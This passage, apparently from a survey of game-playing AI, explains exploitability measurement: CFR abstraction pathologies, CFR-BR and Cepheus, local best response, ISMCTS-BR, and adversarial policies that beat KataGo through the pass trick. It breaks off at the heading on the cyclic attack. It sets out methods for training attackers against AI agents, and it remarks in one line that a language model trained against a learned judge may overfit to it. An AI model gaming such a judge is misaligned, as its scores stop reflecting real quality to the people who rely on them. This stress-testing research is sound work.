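Solving an abstraction more accurately could make a strategy worse. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on two abstractions of about equal size and measured exploitability in the real game as training went on. It fell quickly at first, then rose slowly, even as exploitability in the abstract game kept falling.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) report in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* that exploitability with the ten-bucket abstraction reached a low of 277 mb/g after about 45 minutes and then rose to 305. With the 9,000-bucket abstraction, it fell to 241 within an hour and then rose to 289. A developer who measured exploitability only in the abstract game would have seen steady improvement throughout.

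The likely reason is that an abstraction limits the opponent as well as the player. Bard and colleagues point out that abstracting an opponent's view of the game assumes something about how that opponent can act. CFR looks for the best strategy against opponents who fit that assumption. Early in training, it corrects gross mistakes that would lose to almost anyone. Later improvements can depend on limits that a real opponent doesn't have.

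Rock-paper-scissors gives an extreme example. Suppose the abstraction leaves out the opponent's option to play scissors. The player's best strategy in this smaller game is to play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which wins an average of 1/3 against both rock and paper. Now suppose training moves from always playing rock to the equal mixture, and then to this solution:

| Strategy | Exploitability in the smaller game | Exploitability in the real game |
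|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 4/3 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 1/3 | 0 |
| Paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first step helps in both games. The second removes the last weakness in the smaller game but creates a large one in the real game, where the opponent can play scissors. (A language model trained against a learned judge may overfit in a similar way.)

Another result suggests that an exact solution to the abstract game isn't the best target. In one abstraction, Johanson and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the winner of each hand received a bonus. Under the real rules, the solution computed with no bonus was exploitable for 267 mb/g, and the one computed with a 4% bonus was exploitable for 261. They suggested that the changed payoffs may have masked some of the errors from the abstraction, but they had no firm explanation.

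### Training against a real-game best response

Stopping CFR early would avoid the rise in exploitability, but the lowest point may still be far from the best strategy the abstraction allows. Waugh and colleagues had proved that if only the player uses an abstraction and the opponent plays the full game, refining the player's abstraction never increases exploitability. The equilibrium strategy is then also the least exploitable one the abstraction can represent, because the opponent can choose any reply in the full game.

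Running CFR for an unabstracted opponent would have taken 140 terabytes of memory. Johanson and colleagues solved this problem in 2012 with the algorithm CFR-BR, in which the player still uses CFR but the opponent plays a best response to the player's current strategy on every iteration.

The proof that this works is short. Let σ₁ᵗ be the player's strategy in round t and b(σ₁ᵗ) the best response to it. For any fixed opponent strategy σ₂,

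Σₜ u₂(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂) ≤ Σₜ u₂(σ₁ᵗ, b(σ₁ᵗ)),

because the best response does at least as well as σ₂ in every round. The opponent therefore never has positive regret. CFR keeps the player's regret small too, so the player's average strategy approaches an equilibrium of the game with the unabstracted opponent.

A full best response takes 76 processor-days to compute, which is far too slow to repeat in every iteration. CFR-BR instead picks some of the public cards at random, computes a best response only in the part of the game that follows, and discards that part of the opponent's strategy after the iteration. In the early part of the game, the opponent uses CFR without abstraction. If the early part covers the first two betting rounds, the opponent's strategy needs only about 1 gigabyte of memory on a 48-core computer.

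CFR-BR greatly reduced exploitability without changing the abstractions:

| Abstraction | CFR (mb/g) | CFR-BR (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets, 57 million information sets | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets, 57 million information sets | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011, 5.8 billion information sets | 104 | 41 |

Most of the exploitability of the CFR strategies in this table therefore came from how they were trained, not from the limits of the abstraction. Even with two buckets, where the whole strategy fits on a floppy disk, CFR-BR was less exploitable, at 218 mb/g, than five of the seven programs from 2010.

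CFR-BR gives up some winnings against ordinary opponents in exchange for smaller losses against an unrestricted opponent. In matches using the two smaller abstractions, the CFR-BR strategies lost to their CFR counterparts by 17 to 26 mb/g. Against a program with an abstraction 100 times larger, they also lost by more than the CFR strategies did.

### Cepheus and the lifetime test

The Alberta group hoped CFR-BR would bring exploitability below 1 mb/g. According to Johanson's 2016 thesis, a run with about two terabytes of memory reached 26.6 mb/g and was levelling off. The group then solved the game with no abstraction except merging equivalent suits. The resulting program, Cepheus, appeared in 2015.

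Cepheus used a faster variant of CFR called CFR+, which never lets an action's total regret fall below zero. Suppose an action has a regret of −100 and then starts to gain 1 per round. CFR would not choose it for the next 100 rounds, but CFR+ would have reset its regret to zero and could choose it after one. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proves that the method is sound.

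Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Storing the strategy and regrets would normally have taken 262 terabytes, but compression helped reduce this to 11 terabytes. The computers went through the entire game 1,579 times in 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core. The researchers spent some of that time computing an average strategy, which they discarded because it turned out to be more exploitable than the final one.

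Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mb/g. Its worst-case results in the two seats show that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mb/g to the dealer.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play would not be enough to show that Cepheus is imperfect. They imagine someone who plays a perfect best response for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years:

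200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 milliblinds. The standard error of the player's average winnings over a lifetime is therefore

5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.64 mb/g.

For a one-sided test at the 95% level, the average has to be 1.64 standard errors above zero, or about 1.05 mb/g. The researchers rounded this to 1 mb/g, and Cepheus is just below that threshold. The best responder would win about 60,000 big blinds in a lifetime on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,000 and a 6% chance of finishing behind.

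The earlier programs fell far short of this standard. By the same arithmetic, a best responder's expected winnings against the version of Hyperborean that was exploitable for 135 mb/g would reach 1.64 standard errors after about 3,700 hands, or less than two days at the same pace.

"Essentially solved" describes how long it would take to detect the small weakness that remains. People who pooled their results could detect it sooner. The threshold also depends on luck, because a larger weakness would take equally long to detect in a game with more luck.

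Playing against Cepheus does not reveal how exploitable a program is. Bowling and colleagues had it play two million hands against each of several earlier programs:

| Program | Exploitability (mb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

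Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable program in the group, but it lost less to Cepheus than two of the others did. An equilibrium strategy avoids losing but does not target an opponent's particular weaknesses. Hyperborean 2009's loss to Cepheus is a lower bound on its exploitability, and the true value is more than 20 times as large.

### What the exact calculation required

The researchers needed complete access to each strategy, including the probability of every action with every hand. For the 2010 programs, they got this only because the programmers helped run the calculations. Each strategy also had to produce these probabilities quickly, and PsOpti4, an early Alberta program, was too slow to measure. Finally, a strategy had to stay the same throughout play. Polaris switched between five strategies during its 2008 match against professionals, so Johanson and colleagues measured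 each one separately.

The rest of the information came from the rules of poker, which give the exact probability of every deal and the exact payoff at the end of every hand. The calculation therefore involved no sampling or estimated scores.

The game tree also had to be small enough to search. With fixed bet sizes and at most four bets per round, only 6,378 betting sequences lead to a decision, and the options in each round do not depend on the betting in earlier rounds. No-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, has about 10^160 decision points in the version used in the competition, far too many for this method.

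## Lower bounds from local search and trained opponents

No-limit poker and Go are too large to search completely for a best response. Go has about 10^170 decision points, more than no-limit hold'em. Researchers therefore build an opponent to beat one particular program, and the opponent's winnings give a lower bound on that program's exploitability. Poker researchers first used a search that looks one action ahead. Later researchers trained the opponent through trial and error (reinforcement learning), which also worked in Go.

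### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR) for no-limit hold'em. Like the exact calculation in limit hold'em, LBR requires the program's probability of taking each action with each hand. But it requires these probabilities only for situations that come up during play, so it does not have to go through the whole game.

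LBR tracks the program's range, the probability that the program holds each possible pair of private cards. At the start of a hand, all pairs that don't include LBR's own cards are equally likely. Each time the program acts, LBR applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with that pair, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. The range is exact because LBR uses the program's real strategy and does not group similar hands.

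In the one-card poker game from the previous section, the program always bets with A and bets half the time with B, so after a bet its range is 2/3 A and 1/3 B. Suppose LBR holds X, which beats only B.

LBR then puts a value on each action, counting a fold as zero. The value of a call is

U(call) = w × pot − (1 − w) × c,

where w is the probability of winning against the range and c is the cost of calling. In hold'em, LBR finds w by going through every way to deal the remaining public cards. The value of raising by a further a chips is

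U(a) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)],

where f is the probability that the program folds and w′ is the probability of winning if it doesn't. LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

In the one-card example, the pot holds three chips after the bet and a call costs one, so U(call) = 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. Suppose LBR can also raise by three chips, and the program would then always fold B and fold A half the time. The probability of a fold is f = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. LBR loses whenever the program stays in, so w′ = 0 and U(3) = 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 2/3. This is higher than U(call), so LBR raises as a bluff.

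Both formulas assume that nobody bets again before the players show their cards. This is often false in hold'em, so LBR's values can be wrong. Its average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability, because LBR chooses its actions without seeing the program's cards. It therefore follows a legal poker strategy, and by definition no strategy wins more on average than a best response. A wrong value can only make LBR play worse and lower the bound.

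With n bet sizes, LBR takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary match because it has to determine what the program would do with every possible hand. Lisý and Bowling ran the test on a computer cluster, where a batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes.

### Results for competition programs

Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1 took the top three places, in that order, in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and none of them beat another by as much as 24 mb/g. Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two older versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry. They did not test Baby Tartanian8 because its developers could not take part before the paper's deadline.

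The table gives each program's losses to LBR in mb/g. Where LBR could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two. The 95% margins of error range from 47 to 152 mb/g.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-size and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
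| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,000 mb/g in at least one setting. Folding every hand loses only 750 mb/g, so each program would have lost less than a quarter as much against its worst opponent by always folding. The close matches between the top programs did not reveal this weakness.

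Lisý and Bowling describe Act1 as the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot beat it in the competition. LBR won at most 3,302 mb/g from Act1 and at most 4,020 from Slumbot. But these are lower bounds, so they don't prove which program is more exploitable. When LBR could use 56 bet sizes in every round, Act1 lost more than three times as much as Slumbot.

Most of the losses came from card abstraction, the grouping of similar hands. All four programs had solved a smaller game with grouped hands and only a few bet sizes, so they had to treat a bet of any other size as one of those few. But pot-size and all-in bets were almost always included in the smaller game, and the programs lost thousands of milliblinds per game (mb/g) even when LBR made only these bets. Letting LBR use sizes missing from Hyperborean's smaller game raised LBR's winnings from 4,743 to 5,062 mb/g against the 2013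 version but made no significant difference against the 2014 version.

### Failures of local best response

LBR can win less when it has more options, unlike a true best response, which can ignore the new ones. It won less from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds than with only two sizes. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 mb/g with 56 bet sizes in every round but 1,048 when it could not bet at all.

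This happens because LBR bets too early, as a program that always calls makes clear. The best response to this program is to wait for all the public cards, then go all-in with any hand that is more likely to win than lose. Each player starts with 200 big blinds. The best responder goes all-in on half the hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing the rest, so its average winnings per hand are

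1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds.

LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even if later cards could ruin its hand. It won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

LBR did even worse against a program with no card abstraction, which could tell every hand apart but had considered only pot-size and all-in bets when solving the game. An exact best response limited to those bets wins 90 mb/g against the program, but LBR limited to the same bets lost 536 mb/g. From that result alone, a tester would have learned nothing about how exploitable the program was.

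With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 mb/g from the same program. The program was close to an equilibrium of the game with few bet sizes, but it handled unfamiliar bets badly because it treated each one as a size it knew. Choosing at random between similar sizes reduced its loss only to about 1,981 mb/g. LBR still won 1,849 mb/g when it used only the minimum bet, an all-in bet, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

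The attacker's options therefore matter as much as the program it attacks. Timbers and colleagues cite another study in which LBR's result against a single strategy ranged from −867 to 46 mb/g, depending on which bets it could make. The sensible course is to try several settings and keep the highest result, since each one is a valid lower bound. (If the tester tries many settings on small samples, the highest result may be partly luck, and a fresh set of hands can check it.)

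### DeepStack's evaluation

DeepStack was the first program to beat professional players at no-limit hold'em. Schmid, who helped build it, reports in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) that it won 486 ± 40 mb/g against 33 players over 44,852 hands, after a correction for luck. At each decision, DeepStack searches part of the remaining game and uses neural networks to estimate what would happen after that, instead of looking up an action in the stored solution to an abstraction.

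LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting that Schmid reports. The table compares its winnings with those against the program that had no card abstraction:

| LBR's options | Program with no card abstraction (mb/g) | DeepStack (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-size and all-in bets, last two rounds | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
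| 56 bet sizes in the second round, then fold or call | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The last two rows are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the other program's weakness against unfamiliar bets. The first two rows are much weaker evidence, because the other program did about as well in those rows and was still very exploitable.

None of these results shows that DeepStack has low exploitability. Exploitability is never negative, so LBR losing 775 mb/g gives no better lower bound than LBR losing 383 mb/g. Both results are consistent with a perfect strategy or with one that would lose thousands of milliblinds per game to an opponent that planned further ahead.

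*OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for a program that learned no-limit hold'em entirely by reinforcement learning. The program beat Slumbot by 111 mb/g, and LBR lost to it by about 336 mb/g over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues accept that LBR's loss doesn't prove the program flawless, but they say its exploitability is low. LBR's failure against the program with no card abstraction shows why low exploitability doesn't follow from such a loss. *OpenHoldem* also recommends testing the program against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning to beat it.

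### Training a best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a test of this kind for games in general. They freeze the program under test, so its strategy no longer changes, and train an opponent against it. The opponent can treat the program as part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into a one-player problem. The best strategy for that problem is a best response to the program. If training finds a worse strategy, its winnings are still a lower bound on what a best response would win.

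Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with tree search. It follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Before each move, the attacker runs many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Sample the program's hidden information, such as its private cards, from the exact probabilities given its actions so far.
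2. Play forward from the current position. On the attacker's turns, balance moves that have worked well against moves that the search has rarely tried, with guidance from the network. On the program's turns, use the program's own strategy.
3. Stop at the first position that is new to the search and use the network's estimate of the result. If the game ends first, use the actual result.
4. Update the estimated value of every move on the path.

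The attacker then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the result and the moves the search favoured, so the next search starts with better estimates.

The exact probabilities in the first step improve on an earlier form of the search, which sampled hidden cards without accounting for the program's behaviour. Suppose that in one-card poker the program always bets with A but bets with B only a tenth of the time. After a bet, it holds A with probability 10/11. If the attacker holds X, a call is worth 1/11 × 3 − 10/11 × 1 = −7/11 of a chip compared with folding, so the attacker should fold. A search that sampled A and B equally often would value the call at 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1 chip, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

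ISMCTS-BR normally needs the program's action probabilities. If a tester can see only the program's moves, the attacker can estimate the probabilities by asking for a move many times, or by training a second network to imitate the program. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but the attacker's winnings against the real program still give a valid lower bound.

LBR needs no training, whereas training an opponent takes a lot of computation. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's specialised TPU chips to play games and another four to train the network, which learned from about 200 million positions.

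### Comparison with exact values

Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR where they knew how much an exact best response would win. In the toy game Leduc hold'em, it won 98% of that amount against a program that played at random, and at least 99% against programs that always folded, always called, always raised, or mixed calls and raises equally. The corresponding figures in limit hold'em were 90% against random play and 89% to 100% against the other four.

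These programs are easy to exploit because they ignore their cards. The researchers therefore also attacked strategies produced by ten rounds of CFR+, the algorithm behind Cepheus, which are sensible but have clear weaknesses. Across seven small versions of the bidding card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, ISMCTS-BR won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would. The percentages became less stable as the strategies approached equilibrium, because even a tiny error is a large fraction of a tiny exploitability.

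They also compared ISMCTS-BR with LBR in limit hold'em. Timbers and colleagues give the sum over the two seats, so the figures here are half of theirs:

| Program | LBR (mb/g) | ISMCTS-BR (mb/g) | Exact exploitability (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,155 | 1,135 | 1,165 |
| Plays at random | 2,845 | 3,980 | 4,400 |

LBR does well against the program that always calls because its assumption about the rest of the hand is correct. It finds only 65% of the exploitability of random play, where that assumption is false. ISMCTS-BR, which learns how the program behaves later in the hand, finds 90%. It also does better in no-limit hold'em against a program that mixes calls and raises, winning 47.9 big blinds per hand compared with LBR's 24.4.

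The result was the opposite for Slumbot, a much stronger program. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mb/g from a reconstruction of the 2016 version, less than a third of the 4,020 that LBR had won from the original. LBR reached that figure only because Lisý and Bowling stopped it from betting in the first two rounds. When it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, it won 763. Timbers and colleagues gave ISMCTS-BR no such rule for poker, and they think its main advantage is that it works across many games.

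High recovery rates against simple programs may therefore poorly predict recovery rates against stronger programs. A program that always calls has one large weakness, which training finds quickly. Slumbot's weaknesses depend on the cards and the betting, and ISMCTS-BR evidently missed many of them.

### AlphaZero in Go

Timbers and colleagues then attacked two Go programs that they had trained with AlphaZero's method. One learned to evaluate positions by predicting the final result of the game, and the other learned from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second program won about 77% of the games between them, equivalent to a lead of 207 Elo points.

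ISMCTS-BR won about 40% of its games against this stronger program and about 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the program that lost the head-to-head games was less exploitable, and that developers who looked only at those games could choose the more vulnerable one.

An attacker that plays each seat equally often and wins less than half its games gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. The difference in win rates could mean that one program had a worse weakness, or only that its weakness was easier to learn.

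The attack became much stronger when the new attacker trained against a gradually stronger opponent. It first faced a version of AlphaZero that used only one visit per move, meaning it searched one position before moving. Once the attacker had learned to play against this version, the researchers raised the number of visits to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, and the attacker kept what it had learned at each stage.

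This curriculum raised the attacker's win rate to around 90% against AlphaZero at its full 800 visits. On the scale for preference games, where exploitability is the best opponent's win rate minus 1/2, this gives a lower bound of about 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. AlphaZero already had this weakness when the earlier attackers failed to find it.

The attacker succeeded without an exact model of its opponent. Running AlphaZero's full search inside the attacker's search would have been very slow, so the attacker used only AlphaZero's policy network to predict its replies. AlphaZero still used its full search in the actual games.

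### Effort as a measure of robustness

Exploitability is a poor way to compare programs in games such as Go and chess, which have no luck or hidden information. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent that finds one winning sequence of moves can repeat it in every game. The program's worst case as Black or as White is therefore a single win, draw or loss, not an average.

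Suppose a game of Go cannot end in a draw and Black wins with perfect play. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The value of the game to White is then −1, so the program cannot fall short of it when it plays White. When it plays Black, its worst result is either a win, with a shortfall of 0, or a loss, with a shortfall of 2. Averaged over the two seats, its exploitability is either 0 or 1:

| Program | Shortfall as Black | Shortfall as White | Exploitability |
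|---|---|---|---|
| Always wins as Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses as Black to one rare sequence | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always resigns | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, a program that never varies its moves can have an exploitability of 0, 1/2 or 1. A program that chooses some moves at random can have other values, because an opponent may not know which weakness will appear.

Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how hard it is to train a successful attacker. In Leduc, they compared a program that always folds with a strategy from seven rounds of CFR+. Their exact exploitabilities are 1 and 1.01, so both would lose about the same amount to a best response. But ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ strategy. An attacker only has to stay in the hand to exploit a program that always folds, but it needs different replies in different situations to exploit the CFR+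 strategy.

The effort an attacker needs also distinguishes the Go program that always resigns from the one that loses to a single rare sequence. Developers can measure this effort in training steps, games or computing time and plot the attacker's win rate against it.

Such a measurement gives only an upper bound on the effort needed, because another attacker may find the weakness sooner. The curriculum in Go is an example, since someone who had seen only the first attackers might have judged AlphaZero very hard to exploit. Effort also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the program can practise against it millions of times, while one that can play only a few games may never find the weakness. Timbers and colleagues accept that ordinary match results may matter more in the second case.

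Unlike a single exploitability figure, a trained attacker's games also show the positions in which the program goes wrong, so developers can look for the cause.

### Recent exact measurements of learned programs

Researchers can still compute exact exploitability for many games with hidden information, and since 2025 they have done so for larger games and for programs trained by deep reinforcement learning. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that the usual tests were poor for both small and large games. In a small game such as Leduc, a program meets the same few situations repeatedly and succeeds by getting its probabilities almost exactly right, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Match results in large games can mislead because programs may beat each other in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and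 C beats A.

The paper provides exact calculations for board games in which neither player sees the other's moves. Some use only a 3×3 board, but the hidden moves create millions of situations that a player can tell apart. The calculation divides the work after the first two moves among several processor threads. It takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, so researchers can measure many versions of a program.

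*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability in games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc. It tests a new training method called VRPO, using the same network design in every game and five training runs per configuration. Programs trained with VRPO were consistently more than 15% less exploitable than those trained with the comparison methods, with about 5% more computation. For the largest games in the study, the researchers relied on matches between programs.

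Games can be difficult because of the exploration they require, as well as their size. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks whose exploitability was easy to calculate required little exploration. A program could find good moves without first making a long series of unrewarded ones. The paper introduces longer games that require more exploration but still allow exploitability to be calculated quickly and exactly.

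Its training method, DAGS, reached low exploitability in these games within a fixed computing budget. DAGS uses existing data to choose where training games start. The paper warns that this can bias the learned strategy when information is hidden, and it offers a way to reduce the bias. Such a bias could arise in one-card poker if training games start just after a bet, with the bettor equally likely to hold A or B. A player with X would then learn to call. In the full game, however, the bettor may almost always hold A, in which case the player should fold.

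Exact exploitability is also a check on algorithms that language models write. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it because a program can score well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their particular flaws and still be easy to exploit. The paper computes best responses by linear programming and averages the gains over the players, as in the definition used here.

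Many new games still have no exact measurement of exploitability. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games with hidden information and bluffing, reports exploitability for Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker, and gives reinforcement learning baselines for its other games. Even in Leduc, exploitability differed between algorithms. After 100 iterations, Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR, had nearly reached equilibrium in Kuhn but still performed poorly in Leduc.

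The larger games where exploitability can be calculated exactly could also help improve the tests used in games where it can't. Timbers and colleagues compared ISMCTS-BR with exact best responses only on simple programs and unfinished CFR+ strategies. Researchers could now train a neural network to play a hidden-information game with millions of situations, attack the network with ISMCTS-BR, and calculate how much of its exploitability the attack missed.

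## Trained adversaries against superhuman Go engines

Researchers had already trained an opponent to beat a copy of AlphaZero, but that copy was private and had never played a human, so its strength was uncertain. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. They trained two adversaries. The first won through a scoring technicality, and only when KataGo used very little or no search. The second captured large groups of stones that KataGo could easily have saved, and it won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Human amateurs can beat both adversaries.

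### The precursor in simulated robotics

The idea comes from experiments with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that had learned physical contests, such as penalty kicks and sumo wrestling, through play against old versions of their opponents. These victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long, against a victim whose policy never changed. The adversaries could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network.

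In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The blocker trained alongside the runner won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Replacing the original blocker with the adversary gains 0.86 − 0.47 = 0.39 wins per game, so the duality gap of the original pair is at least 0.39.

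To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by fixing its information about the blocker's position at a typical starting value:

| Runner | Usual blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Can see the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% |

The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone is not enough. The runner that does better against a normal blocker does far worse against the adversary, so neither runner is stronger against both opponents.

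Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner up, and it won at least as often as the first one had.

The attack did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where the adversary controls 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 in sumo between humanoids. The researchers suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes.

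### Access, search and curriculum

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker somewhat more access. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but it could not read the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Anyone with a copy of an engine has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and KataGo's weights stayed fixed.

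The researchers tracked the adversary's computing time as well as its win rate. With enough computing time, someone could beat KataGo by training a better Go player, which they did not want to count as an exploit. They looked instead for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players that KataGo beats.

KataGo combines a neural network with tree search and learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The adversary has the same design but a smaller network, which needs about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position. It started with random weights and played only against KataGo, a procedure the researchers call victim-play. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

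An ordinary search models the opponent as playing like the searching player, so it is bad at setting traps. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo finds the one correct reply, and KataGo's network chooses that reply only 10% of the time. A search that models the opponent as making the best reply values the trap at about 0, so it will choose a safer move that wins 30% of the time. A search that uses KataGo's own probabilities values the trap at 0.9 and chooses it.

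Wang and colleagues built this into an algorithm called adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS). When it is KataGo's turn in a simulated game, the sampling version, A-MCTS-S, draws a move from KataGo's policy network. When it is the adversary's turn in position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated result after move c, and π(c) is the probability the adversary's own network gives that move. S is the number of positions searched so far from x or after c, excluding unfinished positions where KataGo moves next. The first term favours moves that have worked well, the second favours moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant α sets the balance between them.

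The sampling version models KataGo well without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search, which may find a reply that the network alone misses. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, therefore runs KataGo's search every time KataGo moves in a simulated game. This takes a lot of computation. If the adversary searches 600 positions and KataGo searches 4,096, the recursive version adds about 2.5 million visits (600 × 4,096) to a single move.

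As in the attack on AlphaZero, the adversary faced gradually stronger opponents. KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training, and the adversary started against an early one. It moved on to a later network when it won more than half its games. In the run that produced the second adversary, the researchers also increased KataGo's search after the adversary had beaten the latest network without search. That run had 28 stages and ended with KataGo using 131,072 visits per move.

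### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives a small bonus for moving second.

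The first adversary secured one corner and let KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then scattered a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too, which ended the game and gave the adversary the win.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains the scoring. The computer removes a stone only if an algorithm proves that its owner could never save it. It then gives a player an empty region only if the region touches no stones of the other colour. KataGo could easily have captured the adversary's scattered stones but had not yet done so, so they stayed on the board. The large empty region around them touched both colours and counted for nobody. The adversary's corner touched only the adversary's stones, so it counted in full.

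This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's latest network playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the estimated 15,881 V100-days used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After KataGo's last move in each game, its network estimated its probability of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

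An attacker may not need training to use this trick. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win, and it won every game against an earlier KataGo network playing without search.

#### The objection about the rules

Go players objected that KataGo had won these games, because people agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead, and nobody would have let the adversary keep its scattered stones. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, some argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human rules, so the adversary had won under different rules.

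One of the researchers replied that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input and had trained under several rule sets. According to Wang and colleagues, the rules used in these matches were at least as common in training as any others. The researchers had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass more readily against people. KataGo would not have won the published examples under any of the area-scoring rules it supports. At least one critic then withdrew the objection.

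A better reason to discount the attack is that it works only when KataGo searches very little, and people rarely run it that way. KataGo's creator, David Wu, confirmed that the network alone makes this mistake, but according to the same discussion, even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing in his tests. Wang and colleagues found that the attack survived slightly more search. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games when it used the sampling search and 88% when it used the recursive one. The recursive version's win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

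The pass attack is therefore a real exploit of KataGo's network under the rules of these matches. On the scale for preference games, it gives a lower bound of 0.499 on exploitability, where the maximum is 0.5. Under human scoring rules, the adversary would lose the same games and the bound would no longer hold.

### The cyclic attack

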